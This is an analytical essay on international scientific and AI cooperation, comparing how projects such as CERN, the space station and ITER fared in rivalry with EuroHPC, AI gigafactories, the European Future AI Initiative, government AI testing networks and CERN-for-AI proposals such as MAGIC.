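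The break was incomplete because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), which belongs to several states and is based in Dubna, near Moscow. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* says the institute still takes part in CERN's work, although restrictions from March 2022 remain in place. Meduza (2024) reports that the two organisations had already cancelled joint conferences and ended each other's observer status. Ukraine's representative at CERN says JINR has worked with Russian arms manufacturers. Euromaidan Press' *Russian nuclear scientists may still spy on CERN through FSB-linked institute* (2025) repeats his allegations and notes that the institute did not answer a request for comment. CERN's members must therefore weigh a remaining scientific link with Russia against a possible security risk.

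The losses a state would face by leaving best fit all four outcomes. Treaty terms and dependence also matter, but partly because they increase those losses. We cannot tell from these four cases how much each factor contributes, because both surviving projects had a treaty and parts that were hard to replace.

A shared AI data centre would probably resemble CERN more than the space station. Most of its equipment would stand in one country and come from outside suppliers, so the host could carry on without a rival's money. Members could make it harder to leave by dividing essential work among themselves, as in ITER. But a rule against expulsion would be dangerous in a project that trains models, because the other members might have to keep sharing the weights with a government that had attacked one of them.

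### Whether the surviving projects restrained the conflict

Neither the space station nor ITER stopped Russia from annexing Crimea or invading the rest of Ukraine. This is weak evidence against the projects having a smaller effect, because a government willing to accept a major war and severe sanctions is unlikely to change course to protect a joint research project. The projects might have moderated lesser disputes in ways the record doesn't show.

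An incident in orbit is a fairer test because it put the joint project itself at risk. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, and the space station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris. Russia was willing to endanger its own cosmonauts and its most valuable joint asset to test a weapon, so sharing the station did little to restrain it, even in space.

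The United States and Russia did continue to cooperate on matters closely tied to the station. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in July 2026 that talks on the extension had covered technical standards that both countries might use on their future stations, according to The Moscow Times. Russia has also offered to discuss mutual help in emergencies. If the two countries adopted common standards, the station would belong on step 3 for its rival members too. So far they have only talked, and both expect to operate separate stations after 2030.

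The station had more influence on cooperation among countries that were already allies. In 2020 Europe, Japan and Canada agreed to contribute to Gateway, an American-led station planned for orbit around the Moon, and drew on the existing station's treaty for its legal basis. Russia stayed out, despite having worked with the United States on the existing station for more than twenty years, and in 2021 it agreed with China to plan a research station on the Moon.

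### China outside the partnership

China never joined the International Space Station. In 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China or Chinese companies unless Congress authorises the work or NASA meets strict conditions, including a security review. The amendment is named after Frank Wolf, a congressman who feared that China would steal American technology and objected to its human-rights record. Congress has renewed it in later budget laws. NASA can still meet Chinese officials at international conferences.

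China launched the main module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022. It had approved plans for crewed spaceflight and an eventual station in 1992, so the law did not create this programme. China would probably have wanted independence in any case, as it did in satellite navigation. But the law removed one reason to make the two stations compatible or to share emergency procedures. China has also offered places on Tiangong to experiments from other countries, which gives it partners of its own.

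The law probably kept some American technology from reaching China, but nobody can measure how much. It also left the United States with fewer ways to learn about a major competitor's space programme. A group of states that excluded China from a shared AI laboratory would face the same trade-off, and would be wise to keep a separate channel for safety warnings.

### What separates the cases

The table covers these cases and those in the two previous sections. It leaves out organisations that have appeared mainly as results of other projects, such as the European Southern Observatory. The "leader" is the state or organisation best able to continue alone.

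| Case | Prior alignment | Did the leader need its partners? | Ease of military use or theft | Legal form | Cost of exit | Result on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's founding members | Mostly friendly; some wartime enemies | Yes | Low | Treaty | High | 3, arguably 4 |
| Coal and Steel Community | Allies; recent enemies | At first | Medium | Treaty for 50 years | High | 3 |
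| Urenco | Allies | Yes | High | Treaty | High | 2 |
| Wartime atomic partnership | Allies | Less and less | High | Secret agreement between leaders | Low for the United States | 1 in 1946; resumed in 1958 |
| Baruch Plan | Rivals | No | High | Proposed treaty | None, as it never began | Not on the scale |
| Euratom | Allies | Partly | Medium to high | Treaty | High | 2 and 3 |
| China in Galileo | Trading partners, not allies | No | High | Cooperation agreement | Low | 1; became competitors |
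| Future Combat Air System | Allies | France thought not | High | State agreements and company contracts | Medium | 1 for the fighter; combat cloud undecided |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Rivals on better terms | No | Low to medium | Five-year agreement | Low | 3, for the docking design |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Rivals on better terms | Yes, for data | Medium | Agreement for two tests | Low | 3 |
| Nuclear laboratories | Former rivals | Yes, for access | High | Government agreements and contracts | Low | 2 until 2014 |
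| Space station | Former rivals and allies | Yes | Medium | Treaty | Very high | 2; 3 among allies |
| ITER | Rivals and allies | Yes | Low | Treaty without expulsion | High | 2 |
| ExoMars | Partners; relations worsening | Yes | Low | Agreement between agencies | Medium | 1 for the rover mission |
| Russia at CERN | Rivals during most of the period | No | Low | Five-year renewable agreement | Low | 2 until 2024 |

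High exit costs are the clearest common feature of the projects that lasted. Of the six projects with high or very high exit costs, five still exist and the sixth, the Coal and Steel Community, completed its planned term. All six also had a treaty and a leader that needed its partners at least to some extent. Where the leader could manage alone, as in the atomic partnership or the joint fighter, cooperation ended even between close allies.

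Whether the partners were friendly and whether the technology was militarily sensitive are weaker guides to which projects lasted. Rivals kept the space station going, while allies gave up their joint fighter project. Urenco lasted even though its technology could help make bombs, and the ExoMars partnership ended despite having little military value.

The conditions for spillover seem to be different. Apollo-Soyuz and the Joint Verification Experiment were short and easy to leave, but both produced something others could reuse, as CERN did with its convention and budget rules. A project meant mainly to spread its rules may therefore need a working method that outsiders can copy more than it needs to make it hard for members to leave. None of the projects between rivals reached step 4, and CERN, the only project that arguably did, mostly joined states that were already friendly.

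The match between exit costs and persistence is weaker than it looks. If someone had picked these 15 cases at random and rated their exit costs beforehand, the ratings would separate the six lasting projects from the other nine by chance only about once in 5,000 tries. But these cases are famous, and it is hard to rate a project's exit cost without being influenced by whether anyone left. Governments may also choose treaties and shared equipment because they expect to stay, in which case their commitment explains both the high exit cost and the project's survival.

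The 15 cases are also too few to separate the five conditions in the table from one another. Even if each condition had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations. Adding less famous projects would probably weaken the pattern. Most of the defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count probably had a formal founding agreement, so a treaty does not guarantee that a project will last.

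## Shared AI facilities and joint testing in operation or agreed

The shared AI facilities of late 2026 are much younger than most of the historical projects, and some exist only as agreements. The oldest, the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, dates from 2018 and has since taken on larger tasks and new members.

### How EuroHPC divides costs, votes and machine time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with European and national money. EuroHPC's *Leading the Way in European Supercomputing* gives the body's total budget as €8.2 billion and lists 14 supercomputers and ten quantum computers. EuroHPC's mandate runs until the end of 2033.

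The founding regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, capped the EU's contribution at €3.08 billion and required the participating states together to at least match it. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the cap to €4.12 billion. Twice that is €8.24 billion, so the published budget appears to be based on the states paying their full half. If they pay late or too little, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may reduce or suspend the EU's share. Each state can also veto how EuroHPC spends that state's money on applicants from its own territory.

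The Commission has half the votes on the governing board, and the participating states share the other half. If the board cannot reach a consensus, a decision generally needs three-quarters of all votes. The Commission can therefore block any decision, but to pass one it needs the support of states that hold at least half of the states' votes.

EuroHPC owns its largest machines. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one, and the host state, or a group of states that share the machine, pays the rest. Funders receive computing time according to what they paid. At LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, the EU has half the hours, and the countries that co-financed the machine divide the other half on the same basis.

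Suppose a machine costs €400 million over its lifetime. If the EU pays €200 million, the host €120 million and two partners €40 million each, the EU gets 50% of the hours, the host 30% and each partner 10%. The host may invite another state if the Commission agrees, but the newcomer's hours must come from the half held by the host and its partners. Researchers and companies apply for the EU's half, so a country without a machine can still use one.

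Only EU member states may host EuroHPC machines. A state that hosts a large one must normally wait at least five years before it can bid to host one of the next generation, which spreads the machines across the continent. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes about hosting agreements, whereas most joint facilities have no such court.

Before Canada joined, EuroHPC had eleven members from outside the EU, including Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Turkey. These countries can take part only in activities funded by EU programmes they have joined. Britain's membership, for example, covers activities funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and British grant winners also need matching money from their own government (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *UK joins European super-computing scheme*). EuroHPC can also restrict, on security grounds, which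 suppliers may bid to provide its machines.

### From supercomputers to gigafactories

EuroHPC's first supercomputers were for science. In 2024 the EU also gave it the task of running "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with technical help for companies and researchers. There are now 19. They are mainly able to train medium-sized models, so in January 2026 the EU extended EuroHPC's mandate again to cover "AI gigafactories" (EuroHPC JU, 2026), each with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the largest AI factory.

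The EU's plan for AI gigafactories grew before any had been built. In February 2025 the EU wanted four, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared to a "CERN for AI" (Evertiq, *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*). By December 2025 governments were discussing up to five (UKTIN, *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories*). On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC asked for bids to build up to seven.

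Companies will run the gigafactories and pay for most of them, so the comparison with CERN is misleading. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that. If the EU and the states each pay 17%, the companies pay the remaining 66% and all the running costs. As with the supercomputers, the public funders get computing time in proportion to their payments.

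The public money can buy part of the equipment or guarantee the purchase of computing time. EuroHPC chose to buy time in its July call. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes this as acting as an "anchor customer". The guarantee should make it easier for companies to borrow. It also lets governments leave easily once the purchase ends, because they will own nothing, whereas CERN's members jointly own a laboratory they cannot easily replace. The purchase must last at least five years. By then many of the first chips will need replacing, and each government will have to decide whether to buy again.

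Most of the money is still uncertain. DW (2026) reports a target of €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. This roughly fits the 17% rule, which would cap the EU's share at €5.1 billion if the whole sum went on computing equipment. But only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest of the EU money depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which the member states have yet to agree.

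Four of the sites need at least 75,000 advanced processors each and the other three need at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. That would be a very large increase for Europe. But all seven sites together would cost €30 billion (about $34 billion), less than Amazon's New Carlisle data centre alone had cost by October 2026.

Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline to 3 December for one group of sites and 4 February 2027 for the other, to give governments time to finish their budgets and commit money. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months. By comparison, Colossus 2 had its first chips running eight months after work began.

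Not every EU state is taking part. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* names 18 that have joined the purchase of computing time, leaving out nine, including the Netherlands and Belgium. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, lists only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for the larger sites. Euratom was delayed for years by quarrels among members that had to fund the same programme, and did better after 1969, when governments could choose what to join. EuroHPC has had this flexibility from early on, but it allows a state to remain a member without committing to the most expensive work.

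The rules on outsiders are stricter for gigafactories than for the supercomputers. The company or public body that leads a gigafactory must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. EuroHPC can exclude firms from non-participating states if they threaten the EU's security or independence, though in principle it will not exclude firms from countries that sign a cooperation agreement. Each gigafactory will also have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. That body must approve any sensitive access agreement with a foreign organisation, any change of ownership that affects public interests, and any plan to move critical equipment out of the EU.

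These safeguards do not cover the supply of American chips, which the US government could restrict without asking for access to a European-owned site.

### Canada's entry

On 30 October 2026 Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state at a summit with EU leaders in Montreal. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* notes that Canada's most powerful supercomputer ranked 95th in the world, while EuroHPC's JUPITER in Germany ranked fifth. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER and EuroHPC's other supercomputers, and should later be able to use the gigafactories.

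Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that he was open to connecting the machine to the European network. EuroHPC has rules for connecting national machines, but they are written for EU member states, so Canada would probably need a separate arrangement.

A shared desire to rely less on the United States explains the summit's many agreements more simply than spillover from Canada's EuroHPC membership does. Canada and the EU finished negotiating a digital trade agreement and promised to link their instant-payment systems, work together on climate modelling and take first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. OKdiario's *Es oficial* (2026) reports that the trade talks began on 5 March, almost eight months before Canada joined EuroHPC. Membership cannot have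 caused the talks, which were nearly over by then.

An earlier project may have had more influence. Canada joined part of Horizon Europe in July 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Canada latest to join EU Horizon Europe research programme*. Horizon pays for part of EuroHPC, so Canada was already contributing indirectly to the network. Britain also agreed to join Horizon first, in 2023, and entered EuroHPC in May 2024. For both countries, the Horizon agreement had already settled payments and eligibility, which made joining EuroHPC a small extra step.

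That looks like the third mechanism in the theory section, in which existing legal forms make a new agreement easier to reach, and it may not be much more than that. The EU treats Horizon membership as the normal way into EuroHPC, so the sequence partly reflects its admission rules. Both governments were also on good terms with the EU before either agreement, although Britain had recently left it.

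Membership does not make Canada independent of American technology. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Politico that shared computing is one of the most obvious short-term ways for middle powers to cooperate on AI, but that they still depend on the United States (summarised in UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*).

### The European Future AI Initiative

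On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, with the Commission's support. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. This goes further than EuroHPC, whose members share machines but mostly do their own research.

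The seven states plan to set up a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets several EU states run a digital project together, and a non-profit laboratory with the consortium as its shareholder. The consortium will pool the states' computing time. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time among them. Other states may join the consortium later.

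The laboratory is supposed to study subjects that are too expensive for a university team and too far from becoming products for most investors. These include new training methods, tools for scientific research, and "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. The decision not to build another chatbot may help the laboratory avoid Euratom's mistake of developing a reactor after its members' companies had already chosen other reactors.

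Companies have promised most of the initial resources. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, on the Polish newspaper site Super Express, reports that AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, part of the German retail group Schwarz, pledged over €800 million over five years, including computing time and engineering help as well as money. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that the founders did not reveal how much each company would give or how much cash the laboratory would receive. The laboratory will therefore rely on an American company from the start, although it is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States.

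The states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that trains most AI models, and one GPU hour is one such chip running for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contribution equals

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 processors running all year.

No machine runs without interruption. If the processors did useful work 80% of the time, the states would need to set aside about 14,300.

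This is a lot for academic research. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, received just over 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines, about a tenth of the 100 million EFAI might receive each year. But EFAI's allocation would be small compared with what leading companies have. If a modern processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, 11,400 of them need about 23 MW. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW, roughly 55 times as much. On the same assumption, it would hold about 620,000 processors, which could provide 100 million GPU hours in about a week.

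Even so, the laboratory could train a substantial model if it concentrated its hours on one project. An Nvidia H100, a common chip from 2022, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Over 100 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, around seven times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. However, a single training run needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Hours scattered across several national machines would be far less useful, and the founders have not decided which sites will provide them.

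The founders have also not decided who may use the laboratory's research, models or model weights. They want it to practise open science and to produce new companies, but have not set any licences. If the laboratory publishes its weights, members will have no need to steal them and can leave without losing access to them. If it keeps them secret, members will need rules on access and theft like those a jointly owned frontier model would need. The choice will therefore determine how relevant EFAI is as a precedent for such a model.

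### Spillover or a larger programme

EuroHPC's growth fits Lindberg's definition of spillover better than the narrower one used for the five-step scale. The EU expanded EuroHPC's task and gave it new powers, and lawmakers justified the change in 2026 by saying the existing rules were not sufficient for gigafactories. But the supercomputers had not created a problem that only gigafactories could solve, and EuroHPC could have gone on serving scientists without them. The pressure to build gigafactories came from the rapid growth of AI and Europe's lag behind the American and Chinese leaders.

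The same funders also paid for each stage. The Commission proposed the expansions, the EU budget supplied much of the public money, and most of the same governments sat on the board. This is mainly the same project continuing with a wider task. Spillover in a stricter sense would mean that governments accepted an obligation outside EuroHPC because of what they had learned in it, and the gigafactories are not an example of that.

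EuroHPC may still have saved time. The EU adopted a legal basis for the gigafactories eleven months after announcing them, and it could reuse EuroHPC's hosting agreements and its rule tying access to payment. That supports step 3 of the scale, although an organisation reusing its own rules is weaker evidence than another organisation copying them. The Commission might also have found another body for the task if EuroHPC had not existed.

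EFAI is a better candidate for step 4, since its founders are creating a new organisation for a new purpose. The machines they would contribute also exist partly because of EuroHPC. Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg all host or are building large EuroHPC machines, so they have computing hours to offer. Spain also hosts one but is not a founder. Because all 27 EU states belong to EuroHPC, we cannot compare members with non-members within the EU to see whether members are more likely to found such a laboratory.

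Fear of losing access to foreign technology could explain EFAI even if EuroHPC had no influence. At the summit where the seven states launched it, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Moravcsik would expect this kind of outside shock to change what governments want. The link to EuroHPC remains plausible but unproven. The founders' negotiating papers, when historians can read them, may show whether officials used their experience of EuroHPC to argue for the laboratory.

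### The Emirati campus and the Swiss network

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5,000 MW campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies will operate much of the computing capacity. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1,000 MW site that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate, with the first 200 MW planned for 2026. Stargate UAE is much bigger than anything EuroHPC has built.

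The two governments do not govern the campus together, so it is not a joint project in the sense used here. The Emirates control the land, the electricity and much of the money. The United States controls the chips, because exporting them requires an American licence. Either government could stop the campus from growing, but they have no joint council to settle disputes over who may use it.

Washington used its control of the chips to get the Emirates to agree to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent others from diverting the technology. G42 had already sold its investments in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it sought American partners. This is the fifth mechanism from the theory section, in which a participant accepts rules in order to join. Some of the rules also apply outside the campus, so they go beyond an ordinary condition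 of sale.

How long these promises last will probably depend on the chips. The United States found it harder to enforce Russia's promises on missile technology once it needed Russian spacecraft to reach the space station. It will have more influence over the Emirates as long as they cannot buy comparable chips from China, but American companies will also have billions of dollars' worth of equipment in the Emirates.

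Switzerland has tried almost the opposite approach. In January 2024 its foreign ministry and two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with partners that include a Finnish supercomputing centre and the organisation Data Science Africa. Computing centres offer ICAIN time on their large machines, as it does not own one. Researchers who lack such machines, particularly in Africa, use the time for projects of public value.

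| Arrangement | What the participants share | Who controls access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Machine time | The governing board for the EU's hours; host states for theirs | Needs foreign chips and repeated funding |
| EFAI (planned) | Machine time and a laboratory | The laboratory | States have not yet committed the hours |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Data centres with American chips | The operating companies, under American export licences | No joint body to settle disputes |
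| ICAIN | Donated machine time | The computing centres | Any centre can stop donating |

ICAIN spreads access more widely than the other arrangements and creates little risk that a partner will steal something valuable. But its users mostly receive a benefit, and receiving a benefit did not make people more cooperative in Capraro and Marcelletti's experiments. Users who help to choose projects or train the next group may learn more about working together. The network is decentralised, so it can continue if one computing centre leaves, but this also means that no centre loses much by leaving.

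### Testing models together

Governments can also work together on AI without building anything. The United Kingdom and the United States set up institutes to test AI models after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and other countries followed. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed an international network.

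In the network's deliberately modest first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. This let them compare methods without trusting one another with a company's secrets. Small differences in how a laboratory sets up a test can change a model's score, so the institutes had to agree on details before their results were comparable.

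In a second exercise, members tested whether the safeguards of two models worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated thousands of prompts on topics such as crime and privacy, and people checked the models' answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. No single institute could easily have done this, because few have staff who speak all these languages and know what counts as harmful in each place. The larger institutes needed something that smaller partners had, unlike the United States in the wartime atomic partnership.

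A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of private information, and another with hacking. Each exercise was therefore more demanding than the last, much like the small steps that helped groups coordinate in the laboratory experiments. The network's members may not have planned this progression, since AI agents were also becoming more common.

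The network has survived a political change in the United States, its most powerful member. President Trump's administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards standards and national security, but the institute kept working with foreign partners. The network dropped "safety" from its own name at the end of 2025, and the name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. This narrower focus may be why the network lasted, because governments can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on whether to restrict it.

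British and American testers also work together outside the network's exercises. They jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The two countries have shared intelligence since the Second World War, so their cooperation on dangerous capabilities owes more to that relationship than to their work in the network.

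On a smaller scale, Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 to exchange staff and research on AI safety, and they renewed the partnership in 2026. In between, the Canadian institute joined the British one in funding the Alignment Project, an international research programme worth about £15 million at its launch in 2025. Funding research together goes a little further than exchanging staff, but the subject is the same. The two countries were already close intelligence allies, so their cooperation is a poor test of whether joint work creates trust.

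The testing network is most likely to influence others through its methods, as with the nuclear verification experiment of 1988. The AI institutes' published reports make these methods easy to copy, but do not oblige anyone to act. Unlike the two governments in 1988, the institutes have not agreed in advance how anyone will use the results. The network would reach step 3 if a regulator outside it adopted the tests, or if a government refused to approve a model that had failed them.

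### Declarations and the dialogue between the United States and China

If sharing machines or tests changes what governments are willing to promise, members of these projects should also be more likely to sign declarations on AI. Simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the effect. If 60 countries signed a declaration, including all 27 EU states, at least 69% of EuroHPC's 39 members would have signed, against at most 21% of the other 154 members of the United Nations. The EU's habit of acting together would be enough to produce that difference, even if EuroHPC had no influence.

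EuroHPC members from outside the EU are better evidence, and they do not always side with the other members. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. China signed, although it shares no AI facility with the EU. Britain, which had belonged to EuroHPC for nine months, refused, as did the United States. Britain said the statement did not deal clearly enough with global governance and national security, and sharing computer time gave it no reason to change its view on either.

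The same caution applies to the September 2026 call for control of frontier models and the Paris call of November. A useful comparison would exclude the EU states and test whether the remaining members of EuroHPC or the testing network were more likely to sign than non-members with similar alliances. EuroHPC has only twelve non-EU members, so two or three signatures either way would make a large difference. Signing also requires little sacrifice, so it is much weaker evidence of a norm than a government paying for inspections or delaying a valuable model.

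The United States and China have no shared AI facility and have begun with talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

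The agreement shows that two rivals can set up a channel for warnings without first building something together. If they later run a joint project, it will be harder to credit that project with any cooperation that follows, because they had already made the political decision to talk. But AI incidents are harder to report than ships in distress, which the United States and the Soviet Union located together in the 1980s, because a useful warning may reveal what a secret model can do.

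### How soon the record could become informative

EuroHPC has the longest record, but it is probably an undemanding project, because its money comes largely through the EU budget and its members get computing time in return. In the earlier example about trust, eight years of full payment to an undemanding project would raise a government's estimate of the chance that its partner is reliable from 50% to only about 61%. EuroHPC's members also had decades of experience with one another before it began.

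Governments face harder choices over the gigafactories. By 4 February 2027 they must decide how much to commit to the first group of sites, and they then have to agree on an EU budget that provides most of the public money. If several withdraw, it will be hard to argue that cooperation on supercomputers had prepared them for larger commitments. Even if they pay, rivalry with the United States and China could also explain why.

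EFAI offers a clearer test because the states have not yet had to give up anything. It plans to announce further contributors when it starts operating in the second quarter of 2027. Reserving 100 million GPU hours a year means turning away national users who want the same machines, so a state that does this for five years will have shown more commitment than one that only joined the launch. The laboratory could also choose among equally qualified research teams by lottery, as suggested earlier for joint facilities, which would make its effects on researchers measurable within a few years.

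## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project

The European Future AI Initiative is small compared with what some researchers want governments to build together. Since 2023 they have published plans for joint laboratories that would train some or all of the world's most capable models. Supporters often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI". The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested one publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

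### Different projects under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the name. Some would create a publicly funded alternative to commercial AI laboratories or secure more computing power for Europe. Others would set up an international institute to test models, or build frontier models jointly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Brundage calls for a more serious look at merging the existing frontier projects into a single, highly secure one. The legal scholar Frazier proposes a much smaller project, joint research into the risks of AI, and argues that an international body would do this better than national ones.

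RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts these visions into five concepts and proposes comparing them using the "five forces" model. The economist Michael Porter devised the model in 1979 to assess how far competitors, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers limit what a business can earn. RAND suggests that the model could help identify which concept would deliver the most value and what problems its members would have to overcome.

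By that standard, a joint frontier developer would start in a weak position. A few chip companies would set the price of its main input, American and Chinese companies would compete with it, and many potential customers could use a free open model instead. A joint testing institute would need fewer chips and have fewer competitors, but it would depend on companies for access to their models. But Porter designed his model for for-profit firms, so governments can't use it to judge whether a project would make later agreements easier.

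Some European researchers object to the looser uses of CERN's name. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists features that Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, considers essential to CERN's success, including a founding treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and from bodies such as the Commission, and a council with a scientific and a political delegate from each member. The AI gigafactories, which companies will run and mostly pay for, have none of these. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want one large research centre because they think investing in scattered computers is not enough.

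### MAGIC and a ban on other developers

The most radical plan would allow only one organisation to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that governments set up this organisation by treaty and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most or all of the work that people do.

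MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them easier to understand and control. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new ideas. The first products would be specialised tools for medicine and other sciences. All members could have the results, since information costs almost nothing to copy.

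Governments would enforce the ban by requiring cloud-computing companies to refuse large training runs, and would check that other members did the same. Later they would also track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest limiting a training run to 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. A run of that size takes about 700,000 hours on a single H100 chip, on the assumptions used earlier for the European Future AI Initiative. The initiative's planned allocation would reach the limit in under three days, and Colossus 2 in just over an hour. A ban at that level would therefore cover most of the shared AI facilities governments are now planning, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit as training methods become more efficient.

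Hausenloy and colleagues also want MAGIC to be one of the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and risk prison for revealing secrets. It might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. They acknowledge that a single closed site could slow research on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also acknowledge that not every member could take part in the most sensitive work, so many states would join the ban but only a few would do advanced research.

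MAGIC is intended to support later cooperation by laying the groundwork for safe regulation in the long term. But under the proposal, the United States and a few other countries would first adopt national bans, then turn them into a treaty, and only then create MAGIC, so the hardest cooperation would have happened before the laboratory opened. The proposal leaves aside whether this is politically possible.

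Hausenloy and colleagues' main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Companies could switch to substitutes that did the same job, but Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far of a safer way to build AI that could replace current methods.

### A European laboratory with two levels of security

*Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is less ambitious and does not depend on a ban. It proposes a European laboratory that would train large models, develop applications and hardware, and study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing power and staff spending would go to basic research, which quick commercial projects might otherwise displace.

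The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The Centre for Future Generations compares this with the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, whose seven-year budget is about three times as large. Less encouragingly, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre had cost about as much by October 2026 as the laboratory would. The companies behind the European Future AI Initiative have promised that project about €160 million a year, less than 2% of what the laboratory would need a year, though states may add computing time.

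The first members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, along with trusted Horizon partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later through a tiered membership, without access to sensitive technology. Representatives of the member countries would make the final decisions. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems.

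Security would also have two levels. Most work at the lower level would take place at universities and companies across Europe, under programme directors with wide freedom to choose partners. The upper level would cover research with possible military uses, such as new cyber defence methods that could also help an attacker. Teams inside the laboratory would do this work, with very little outside collaboration.

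The think tank recommends the same legal form that EuroHPC has, because it would let the laboratory start quickly within the EU's existing framework. Private partners would provide some of the core funding, so by Cairne's criteria this laboratory would not be a CERN either. The laboratory would also earn income from licences and from renting out computers, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests spending this on more research or using it to reduce the cost to taxpayers.

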